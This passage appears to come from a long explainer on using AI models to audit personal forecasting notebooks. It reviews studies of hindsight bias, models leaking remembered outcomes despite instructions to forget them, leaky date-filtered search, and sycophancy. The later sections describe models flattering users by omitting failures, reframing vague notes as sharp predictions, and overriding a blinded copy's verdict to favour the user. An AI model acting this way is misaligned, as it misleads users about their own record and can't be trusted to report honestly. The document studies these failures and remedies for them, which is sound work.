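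The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed through bad luck.

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instructions after success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
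| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

In two of the lessons, the models gave opposite advice after the same kind of bad luck. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and that the choice had been sound. Grok 4.7 wrote, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." According to the log for Grok's task, failures were independent. The better tool had worked in 155 of 180 runs, compared with 119 for the other, but Grok still switched to the worse tool in the next session.

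Each model read only its own lessons, so the table can't show whether a model wrote bad advice or followed its own advice too readily. The printed examples suggest both can happen. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. That is sensible advice after a failure, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run in which nothing had failed yet.

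Nakayashiki also tested a note that said to use the worse tool first but gave no reason. Kimi K3 never followed it, and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 cases. Yet lessons drawn from bad luck, which did give reasons, changed both models' choices more than a tenth of the time. An explanation of why something failed may be persuasive because it looks like evidence.

Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' choices. When the worse tool had just succeeded, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs when given the lesson from that success and in 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. The effect was largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

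Nakayashiki suggests that this difference may come from ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model must first think about why the attempt failed and then propose ways to prevent such failures, which implies that somebody did something wrong. When the worse tool succeeds, the log itself contains reasons not to use it again. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

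Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome", and to recommend something different only if the decision was unsound. This reduced the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This reduced the average to 3.1%.

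The second change helped more on average, but it combined two differences, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Mistral Large 4 hardly improved with either change, and Grok 4.7 did better with the note about judging the decision. Every failure in the experiment was bad luck, so nobody tested whether a model that becomes readier to say "nothing needs to change" would miss a tool that really has broken.

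### From tools to sources

A good source resembles the better tool in these tasks. If a newsletter's 80% forecasts are well calibrated, one in five of the events won't happen. An assistant asked to explain each miss might save the note, "This newsletter underestimates court delays." The next time the newsletter forecasts the outcome of a court case, the assistant would read that warning and give the forecast less weight. The warning may be right, but it rests on a single event that the newsletter's overall record already includes.

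The experiment gives some support to keeping such explanations out of later grading. It also suggests changing the question, since "Why did this forecast fail?" presupposes a fault. An auditor could ask the same question about hits and misses, such as whether the result justifies changing the source's weight, and accept "no" as an answer.

The result for lucky successes is less likely to carry over. Nakayashiki's tasks provided hundreds of recorded runs to compare with one lucky success. An owner who remembers that an obscure blog predicted a bank failure usually has no list of the blog's other predictions. Without that list, nothing in the notebook contradicts a lesson such as "this author understands banks".

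The two studies also give little reason to call any model free of hindsight bias in general. GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the cases above, but its probability estimates rose by 46 points when Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort showed little bias even without that instruction, but in Nakayashiki's study, where it ran at its default settings, it followed unlucky lessons in one case out of eight. A model that shows little bias in one of these tasks can still show it in the other, and an audit includes both.

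Neither study used real forecasting records or tested how a model turns words into a probability. Jhang's models estimated how likely an event was from a description of the situation, which is close to judging how difficult a forecast was. They didn't have to decide what somebody meant by "might well". The studies therefore don't show whether knowing the outcome makes a model read those words as 70% instead of 50%, which matters at least as much for the score as judging difficulty. Jhang also told the models only that an event had happened, never that it hadn't, although a notebook usually contains many forecasts of events that didn't happen.

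An auditor could test both with some of the owner's notes. Notes about private matters are best, such as whether a builder would finish a kitchen by June. In separate sessions, the auditor would tell the model that the kitchen was finished on time, that it wasn't, or nothing about the outcome, and ask each time what probability the note expressed. If the answers varied as little as GPT-6.1 Sol's did in Jhang's experiment, 20 notes would be enough to measure the average shift to within about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the one Fischhoff found in students.

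Such a test works only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. For a note about an election or a war, leaving the result out of the prompt may not be enough.

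## Asking a model to forget what happened

To judge how difficult a forecast was, an auditor needs to know how likely the event looked at the time. Few privately recorded forecasts have a corresponding market price from that day, so an auditor might ask a model, "Using only what people knew on 10 January 2022, how likely was this?" Researchers call this simulated ignorance. A model has true ignorance of an event only if its training data end before the event happened.

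In Jhang's experiment, models could set aside an outcome that the prompt had revealed in a single sentence. Knowledge from training is harder to isolate. A model may have learned about an election from thousands of articles, many of them written after the result, and nothing marks which of its beliefs about the candidates came from the later articles.

### Nine models told to stop at January 2023

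*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ignorance with true ignorance on about 475 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the nine models tested, so every model had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen the answers. The models answered all the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, models given it would do about as well on the older questions as on the newer ones.

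Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones, the latter barely better than always answering 50%. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two scores. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly in training. Most notebooks about world affairs mainly cover such events.

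The remaining gap averaged about 0.07, which is large enough to reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose a model supplies the baselines for the five invented notes, and hindsight improves the baselines' Brier score by 0.07. The notes' skill then falls from 0.144 to −0.144, so a writer who beat the market appears to have done worse than it.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once they had the instruction. The three models trained for long reasoning did better than the other six on the new questions, but they also kept more of their unfair advantage on the old ones. Their gap was 0.097 when they wrote out their reasoning, compared with 0.067 for the others. With so few models in each group, that difference may not hold more widely. Although the forecasts were still too good, an automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the explanations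 from either group. People who checked a sample of 36 explanations agreed with it 94% of the time.

One of the old questions was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that such ceasefires are rare within a year, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point and answered 4%. Nothing in the printed reasoning mentions anything later than January 2023, and 4% may have been a good forecast at the time. A reader can't tell from this one answer whether memory of the outcome helped. The leak shows up only in the average over many questions, and that average is little use to somebody who wants a baseline for a single note.

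### Were the newer questions harder?

The gap could instead exist because the newer questions were harder to predict. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These forecasts had nearly the same Brier scores for both groups, 0.232 for the old questions and 0.243 for the new ones.

This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because people forecast each question from the day it opened, while the models had to forecast all of them from January 2023. A model that perfectly followed the instruction to forget would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead for the old questions and more than two years ahead for the new ones. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from this difference in horizon rather than from knowledge of the outcomes.

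A better check compares two models on the same questions. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 came after the end of GPT-5.1's training data but before the reported end of DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions too new for either model, it did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21, so its advantage wasn't simply due to better forecasting. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. If the date alone explained this, both models would have got worse at the same time.

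The comparison still rests on two models and one quarter, and DeepSeek may have done better partly because it knew more about the autumn of 2024, without remembering any of the answers. A model pretending to be in January 2023 shouldn't use that knowledge either, but the difference of 0.068 therefore measures everything the model learned about the period, not only remembered outcomes. The checks make it hard to explain the gap without leakage, but they don't measure exactly how much of it comes from leakage. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier.

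### Keeping quiet and forecasting

Some tests don't require a forecast. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to imagine a day before an unexpected event, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, and asked for the event's exact date. Nobody could have known the date in advance, so the only honest response is to decline. They counted only events whose dates the model knew when asked directly.

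GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the true date of the event 67% of the time when the imagined day was a week before it, 34% when it was a month before, and 12% when it was a year before. Telling the model not to use later information reduced these figures to 38%, 9.5% and 3.5%.

More recent models have the same weakness. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used similar questions and found that GPT-5.4 gave away the date 50% of the time when the imagined day was one day before the event, but only 7% of the time when it was 30 days before. Claude Opus 4.6 did about the same, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the date more than 40% of the time at every distance. Notes about the coming week may therefore be the hardest for a model to judge without hindsight.

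Models leaked less when instructed to "use only information available before" a date than when instructed to assume that today was that date. They also leaked less when the restriction came before the question instead of after it. An auditor who has to rely on an instruction should use the first wording and put it before the question, but a safeguard that depends this much on phrasing and position is weak.

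A model asked to forget what happened may stop giving the true answer but give an unreasonable one instead. In another *ExAnte* test, models predicted the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and Liu and colleagues counted any answer within 3% of the real price as a leak. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%, but it also raised the average distance between the model's predictions and those of human analysts from $72 to $491, which is more than most of the shares cost. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leaks fell from 36% to 6%, and its distance from the analysts hardly changed. For an audit, GPT-4o's unreasonable predictions would be as bad as the leaks, because even a poor forecasting record would look good next to them.

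### Showing, hiding and changing the date

An instruction that names a date can also bring in knowledge of that date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 to 2026, using the figures as officials had published them at the time. For each month, a model wrote eight ideas about the market's direction. It did so under four conditions:

- with the date and other context that could identify the month;
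- with the date but without the other context;
- with neither;
- with the real figures under a false date, five and a half years off.

Jia measured how much more often the models expected falls in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008 and March 2020, than in 36 calm ones. To find the effect of the date, Jia measured how much this gap changed when the date was added to undated figures. For the false dates, Jia calculated the gap twice, grouping the months into crisis and calm first by their false dates and then by their real ones. If the first gap is larger, the model followed the false date more than the figures.

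The table shows the seven models for which Jia could compare a measured knowledge cutoff with the developer's published one. The two effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the date | Effect of a false date | Right year guessed from undated figures | Measured cutoff | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +21.5 | +16.1 | 100% | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +32.6 | +45.0 | 95% | October 2025 | January 2026 |
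| GPT-5.4-mini | +14.4 | +18.7 | 49% | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.3 | +49.5 | 20% | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +25.6 | +31.1 | 80% | June 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +16.7 | +24.2 | 96% | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | +0.8 | 18% | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Jia could measure the effect of the date for 14 models. The effect was clear in ten, which included all six models from 2026 and none of the three from 2024. The same ten also made predictions that matched false dates. They tended to predict falls when figures were labelled with a date from the financial crisis, even if the figures came from another time.

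Part of this effect is legitimate. Somebody living through October 2008 knew that banks were failing, and would have been gloomier than a reader who saw only a table of economic figures. Jia describes the effect as knowledge of the period, not necessarily of the outcome. But a model has no obvious way to recall the mood of October 2008 without also recalling how bad the following months were, so telling it to "assume it is October 2008" is a doubtful way to put it in the position of somebody who was there.

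Hiding the date may not prevent hindsight bias, because some models can work out the date from the economic figures. When Jia showed models the undated figures and asked what month they came from, GPT-5.5 got the year right every time for months up to the end of 2024. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v4-flash did so at least 95% of the time. Inflation, interest rates and unemployment together can be enough to identify a month. These models were asked to work out the date, though, and may not do it unprompted. Qwen3.6-27B got the year right only 9% of the time, so hiding the date should work fairly well for that model.

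An auditor also has to remove more than the date. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other context added 19 points to the crisis gap, more than the date did. A note about world events is full of such context, since the name of a candidate or product can date it to within months. The auditor could replace the names, but "candidate A will beat candidate B" gives the model no way to judge how likely that was. Removing dates is more useful when the model interprets a note's wording than when it estimates how hard the forecast was.

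### When a model's memory really ends

Simulated ignorance is unnecessary for events after a model's knowledge cutoff, so an auditor needs to know the cutoff date. Jia estimated it by giving models only a date, asking 20 times what the market did next, and finding the last month for which they still recalled an answer. Of the seven estimates in the table, five were three to eight months earlier than the published cutoff, one matched it, and GPT-5.4-mini's was a month later.

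Notes from those last few months may be unsafe to use because training data thin out gradually. A model that can't recall the market's direction in November may well recall who won an election that month. The estimate also depends on the threshold Jia chose. Other reasonable thresholds moved most of the cutoffs by no more than a month, but moved one by nine months. It is safer to treat the published date as the earliest possible limit and leave a few months' margin after it.

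Results for one copof a model may not carry over to another. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19 points to 6.

### Search results from the future

If a model can't forget, the auditor might give it news from the time of the forecast and tell it to rely on that. This works only if none of the news is from later. For each of about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* examined around 100 pages from Google and 100 from DuckDuckGo, with both search engines set to exclude anything published after the question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

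About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because the older pages had had more time to change. The earliest notes in a five-year notebook are therefore the most exposed to this problem.

Some of these leaks are easy to miss. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war by 2024, which revealed that none had broken out. A search engine can also reveal later events through which old pages it returns, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* showed with the search for "jan 6".

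Leaked information was much less of a problem for a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the cutoff. Removing every suspicious response changed its Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The system used different search services, and the researchers checked the extracts it received rather than whole pages, which may explain much of the difference from the Google figures.

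The low rate is somewhat less reassuring than it looks. A second model flagged the leaks, and Alur and colleagues checked 502 responses by hand and found that it had missed 9 of 25 leaks. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of searches. If 1.65% of results leak independently and a question takes 20 searches, about 28% of questions will have at least one leak.

The leak rate can also change with the model that searches. On another set of questions, Alur and colleagues found that 17% of the searches by gpt-oss-120b leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. Its Brier score of 0.108 would have been the best of any model they compared, but they called the result a mirage. An auditor who picked the baseline model by its score on past events would have chosen the one that made the most use of the leaks.

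### Accounts that people write afterwards

A published article can show hindsight bias without stating the outcome, like the shortened notebook entry about the bridge. In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) studied 40 real Wikipedia articles and ran three experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. They found hindsight bias in articles about various events. The bias was stronger when people felt a greater need to make sense of the event, and its size also depended on whether verifiable information about the causes was available. They found no evidence that content policies made a difference. They expect the problem to be worst in research reports, written expert opinions and coverage of disasters, all of which a conscientious auditor would probably consult.

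Wikipedia keeps its old versions, so an auditor can open the page as it stood on the day of the note. Liu and colleagues used archived versions this way to decide which facts were available before a given date. But an old page may contain little about a subject that nobody considered important yet, and some subjects had no page at all.

### Training a model to notice what it shouldn't know

Ding and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to recognise later facts, instead of telling them to ignore those facts. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of sample answers, explaining which facts nobody could have known by the stated date and whether each answer was acceptable. The small models learned to write such critiques, then answered new questions without writing one.

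On the questions about dates of unexpected events, the smaller model's leaks fell from 77% to under 1%. But a model can score perfectly on those questions by learning not to answer. In a second test, the models had to give facts about a subject as of a past date, so declining didn't help. On that test, the larger model's leaks fell from 23% to 12%, and the share of accurate claims rose from 69% to 74%. The content of the critiques mattered. When Ding and colleagues trained the smaller model on critiques of factual errors in general, its leaks on the second test stayed at about 22%.

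So the training didn't make the models worse at the task they practised. An auditor who used one would still be using a less capable model than GPT-5.4, which leaked only slightly more on the second test (13%) without special training, and 81% of whose claims were accurate. Most people also can't retrain the strongest models, because the developers don't release the weights. Neither test asked for a probability, and a model may learn not to mention that Finland joined NATO but still give that event a 95% chance.

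### Checking every claim

The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* has a model split the explanation for its forecast into single factual claims, then checks each one. Statements of the outcome or its consequences always count as leaks. General background, such as the number of judges on the US Supreme Court, never does. For every other claim, the program searches for the date when the fact first became public. If it finds a leak, the model tries again, and the final forecast may use only claims that passed.

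To measure how much the leaks mattered, the study weights each claim by its influence on the forecast. Let φ be the average change in the forecast when a claim joins a random selection of the others, and let ℓ be 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise. The leaked share of the reasoning is

sum of |φ| × ℓ ÷ sum of |φ|

If three claims have influences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and only the last one leaked, the leaked share is 50%, although only a third of the claims leaked.

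The study tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of past events. Each table cell gives the accuracy, then the leaked share.

| Task | No date limit | Told the date limit | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court cases (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.205; 0.3% | 0.201; 0.1% | 0.228; 0.8% |
| Basketball salaries (relative error, lower is better) | 26%; 24% | 34%; 17% | 38%; 6% |
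| Ranking share returns (correlation, higher is better) | 0.54; 17% | 0.52; 3% | 0.17; 0.1% |

The court cases had hardly any leakage to remove, and the checking made the forecasts slightly worse. On the other two tasks it removed most of the stated leaks, but accuracy fell too. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the share returns covered the first months of the pandemic, which nobody could have known about on the starting date of 1 December 2019, so a forecaster without hindsight should do badly. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from discarding useful facts that the program couldn't date, and the scores don't separate the two causes.

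Telling the model the date limit cut the leaked share from 17% to 3%, but the correlation barely moved, from 0.54 to 0.52 (last row, middle column). The model apparently stopped mentioning the pandemic but still ranked the stocks much as if it remembered it. Claim-checking can catch only what a model writes down. In the last step, the model still remembers what happened, and only an instruction tells it to base its forecast on the approved claims alone. It can also choose facts that were public before the date limit but point towards the outcome it remembers.

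The method needs many model calls and searches for every forecast, which makes it expensive for a notebook with hundreds of entries. It also relies on the web to date each claim. It is better suited to rejecting a bad baseline than to approving a good one, because a leaked claim proves that something went wrong, but finding no leaked claims in an explanation is only weak evidence that the baseline is good.

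### Models that stop at a date

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on text from before a chosen date, and Jia cites several projects that do this. For notes from 2021, an auditor would use a model whose training text stops at the end of 2020, and would not need to tell it to forget anything.

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date has less to learn from, and developers must train it separately from the strongest current models, so it will usually be less capable. Auditing a five-year notebook requires either several such models with different cutoffs or one whose training text ends before the first note, which would know nothing of the following years. The training text must also have reliable dates, which is hard to ensure. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* describes a page supposedly last updated in 2020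 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Later knowledge could also enter through the examples developers use to teach the model to follow instructions, if a newer model wrote them.

An older model that is still available can serve the same purpose more cheaply, but it may know too little about recent events. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues had their system forecast markets that were still open, which ruled out leaks. Its underlying model, OpenAI's o3, had training data ending in October 2023. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 when it could search for news and 0.361 when it couldn't (lower is better). The second score is much worse than answering 50% every time, so a model whose training data ended almost two years earlier could not stand in for an informed reader at the time.

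A model with an early cutoff therefore needs copies, saved at the time, of the news published between its cutoff and the date of the note. The owner's saved articles can supply some of these. But they contain only what the owner chose to read, so a baseline built from them shows what a reader of those articles might have expected, which may differ from what a well-informed person would have thought.

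## When the record belongs to the person asking

An assistant that doesn't know how events turned out could still favour the person whose notes it is reading. It could produce a flattering reconstruction, a retelling that makes vague or mixed notes look like clear, correct predictions, even though every sentence in it can be true.

Suppose a notebook contains 20 forecasts, of which eight came true, four came close and eight failed. A strict reader would report a hit rate of 40%. A flattering assistant leaves out four of the failures because they sound more like musings than forecasts, which makes 8 hits out of 16, or 50%. It counts the near misses as hits because the owner had the right idea, which makes 12 out of 16, or 75%. Then it sets aside two more failures as bad luck, because nobody could have foreseen the strike or the storm behind them, and reports 12 out of 14, or 86%.

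Each of these decisions is defensible on its own, since some notes are musings and some good forecasts fail because of a storm. But the assistant was wrong to look for musings and bad luck only among the failures. The eight hits probably include a few musings too, and one or two forecasts that came true by luck.

Sources can benefit in the same way. Suppose six of the notes cite a newsletter and three of their forecasts came true. The assistant can truthfully write that the newsletter was the source for three of the owner's best calls. If it also blames the three misses on timing, without mentioning that they cite the same newsletter, the owner will trust a source that was right half the time as if it were nearly always right.

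### One note, three readings

An auditor has the most room to flatter a forecaster when it turns the forecaster's words into a probability. In an invented example, someone writes on 3 October, "The ferry company looks shaky. Might not last the winter, but people said that last year too." The company goes bankrupt in February.

A flattering reader tells the owner, "You saw in October that the ferry company wouldn't last the winter." This changes "might" to "would", omits the remark about last year, and implies a probability of about 85%. A hostile reader relies on that remark and concludes that the owner was repeating gossip without believing it, which implies about 15%. A neutral reader uses the whole note. "Looks shaky" puts the risk well above that of an ordinary company, "might" leaves the question open, and the remark about last year lowers the figure again. About 35% seems reasonable,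 as does anything from 25% to 45%.

| Reading | If the company fails | Brier score | If the company survives | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 85% | 0.02 | 15% | 0.02 |
| Hostile | 15% | 0.72 | 85% | 0.72 |
| Neutral | 35% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.12 |

If the company had survived, the flattering reader would have praised the owner for not joining the panic, and the hostile reader would have called the note a false alarm. These two readers would have swapped numbers, while the neutral reader would still have answered 35%. Nobody can recognise flattery from one reading of one note, because 85% is a possible interpretation. It becomes visible when the same model reads the same note, is told the opposite outcome, and gives a different number.

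Comparing the score with a baseline gives credit to somebody who raised the alarm, though the neutral score of 0.42 may look harsh on its own. If most people in October gave the company a 10% chance of failing, their Brier score is 0.81, which is far worse than the note's.

Hindsight makes a success look easy to predict, whereas a flatterer also says that nobody else saw the bankruptcy coming. The errors in the notes and the baselines partly cancel in an ordinary hindsight-biased audit, but they add up in a flattering one. In the example with five notes, moving the notes 0.1 towards the outcomes and the baselines 0.1 away from them raises the skill score from 0.144 to 0.58.

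### How people grade their own forecasts

People did all this without AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from experts on politics and economics for about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he returned to the experts after the outcomes were known, he could compare their memories with the probabilities he had recorded. Like the people Fischhoff and Beyth asked about Nixon's trips, they tended to remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they had been.

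Experts whose forecasts had failed seldom concluded that their view of the world was wrong. Some argued that the conditions for the forecast had never arisen, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen, or that politics is too unpredictable for them to be judged on a forecast. Any of these arguments can be correct, but experts showed their bias by using them far more often after failures than after successes. Hardly anybody whose forecast came true pointed out that it had nearly failed. A language model can supply all of these excuses in seconds, and the record's owner, who may remember being surer than they were, is unlikely to object.

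Fixed rules help when forecasters grade their own predictions. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss and briefly explains why. The report doesn't edit the original wording or quietly change old verdicts. Through the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its accuracy was 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials.

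A partial is a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company that made it. Because the writers grade themselves, they warn readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, so the accuracy is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial counts as a miss, half a hit or a hit. Only 8 of the 59 forecasts from earlier years were partials. The 2025 forecasts may have been harder to settle, or the writers may have graded more leniently, but we can't tell which from the totals.

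The writers say that their misses usually had the timing wrong more than the direction, which is one of the excuses Tetlock heard, but they don't let this change the grade. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, and it is still a miss, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Gary Marcus, who gave himself seven out of seven where a critic gave him 3.25, had no such rules. The report's hit rate still doesn't measure skill. Its writers point out that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, but they don't estimate how unlikely.

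### What models do when the user has a side

An assistant can flatter people by choosing which true things to mention. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, which ranged from dividing a portfolio to forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Given the same opening messages, 102 other models were about as sycophantic on average, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

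Participants who leaned in opposite directions nevertheless ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, apparently because they learned something from the AI's advice and allowed for its slant. That is encouraging for advice but less so for audits, because an owner who hears about eight successes can't work out how many failures the assistant left out without rereading the notes, which they wanted to avoid.

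Personal information about the user seems to make models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models messages from invented users and counted how often a model went along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points. A past conversation full of personal details also raised it, even if the details belonged to somebody else, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. An assistant that has read five years of a person's notes has a very detailed profile of them. The experiment didn't test this case, but it gives a reason to show the model one note at a time.

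A clean way to measure sycophancy is to keep the text the same and change only the user's place in it. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, told models about a bet between the user and a friend on a factual question. The user was right half the time, so a fair judge would have sided with the user in 50% of cases. A Gemini 2.5 model did so in 56% and GPT-4o in 53%, but Mistral Large did so in only 45% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 43%. The bias against the user disappeared when there was no bet and the user just asked, "Am I right?" Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that some models overcompensate when favouring the user would hurt somebody else. If so, a forecaster might get a more lenient grade when assessed alone than when compared with a rival.

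Those biases are small because the questions had correct answers, and models have more freedom when the answer is a matter of judgment. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models either side of a moral conflict, and in 48% of cases the models told whichever party was asking that they were not in the wrong. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed nearly every time with each of two opposite opinions about cats and dogs, but it never agreed that the Earth is flat. Deciding what somebody meant by "might" is closer to a matter of judgment than deciding whether a company went bankrupt, so flattery is likely to do more damage when a model reads a note than when it resolves the outcome.

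Cautious wording doesn't prevent a model from favouring one interpretation. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined how models interpret ambiguous social situations, such as a puzzling message from a teacher, and found that 63 of 72 responses favoured a single interpretation while hedging it with words like "maybe" and "possibly". The models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person versions and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A model auditing a forecasting record could likewise call a note ambiguous and then grade it as if its meaning were clear.

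None of these studies asked a model to grade a forecasting record, so it is an inference that models flatter forecasters, and the size of the effect is unknown. Results also carry over poorly from one kind of sycophancy to another. In a review of 70 papers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found one benchmark that ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another that ranked it as the least. One of the four tests in Syco-bench resembles an audit because it credits the same idea either to the user or to somebody else, but a model's result on one test does little to predict its results on the others. Instead of relying on benchmark results, a record's owner who wants to know how much a particular assistant flatters them would do better to adapt that test by submitting the same notes in separate sessions, once as their own and once as a stranger's.

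### Asking a copy that doesn't know whose side is whose

The simplest remedy for a model that favours its user is to tell it not to. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with hiding the user's identity. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees and dirty dishes, and always gave the model both people's accounts in full. They changed only the labels, so that each account was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side".

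The researchers measured the model's support for each person's account in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would side with that person. Relabeling an account from "their side" to "my side" raised its log-odds by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a rise of 9.3 would take the probability of siding with the person whose account was relabeled from about 1% to about 99%.

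Prompt instructions did not remove the bias. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 whether Qwen was told not to be sycophantic, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know. Most of the instructions left GPT-4.1 with a bias of between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person by 5.9.

Christian and Mazor's alternative, which they call self-blinding, makes use of the fact that a program can start a fresh copy of a model at any time. It works as follows:

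1. The model receives the whole question, including which side is the user's.
2. It writes a version without that information, in which the two people are "Person D" and "Person Q".
3. It sends this version to a new copy of itself, which has seen nothing else.
4. It reads the copy's answer and then answers the user.

The models were bad at the middle two steps. They rarely consulted a copy about a dispute, and when they did, they often left out necessary facts. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the neutral versions themselves and gave the models the copies' answers. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 79% of the time, and Qwen 85%. Both models still favoured the user, but much less than under any of the instructions.

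The remaining bias came from the last step, where GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and in 76% when it didn't. The copy had read the same two accounts, so the only extra information GPT-4.1 had for overruling it was who was asking. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy. An auditor can prevent it by recording the copy's verdict as the grade and not letting the assistant change it.

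Removing the information within the same conversation doesn't work nearly as well. In a companion experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor compared GPT-4.1's answers with those it gave without seeing the applicant's race or gender. When it saw that information and had no instruction to ignore it, its answers differed from the blind ones by an average of 3.9 in log-odds. The difference rose to 9.2 when the prompt told it to answer as if it didn't know, and was 7.3 when the conversation also included a version of the case with the information removed and asked it to consider only that version. The instruction may work better with newer models, since those in Jhang's experiment could set a disclosed outcome aside when told to. But starting a fresh session takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model's ability to ignore what it has seen.

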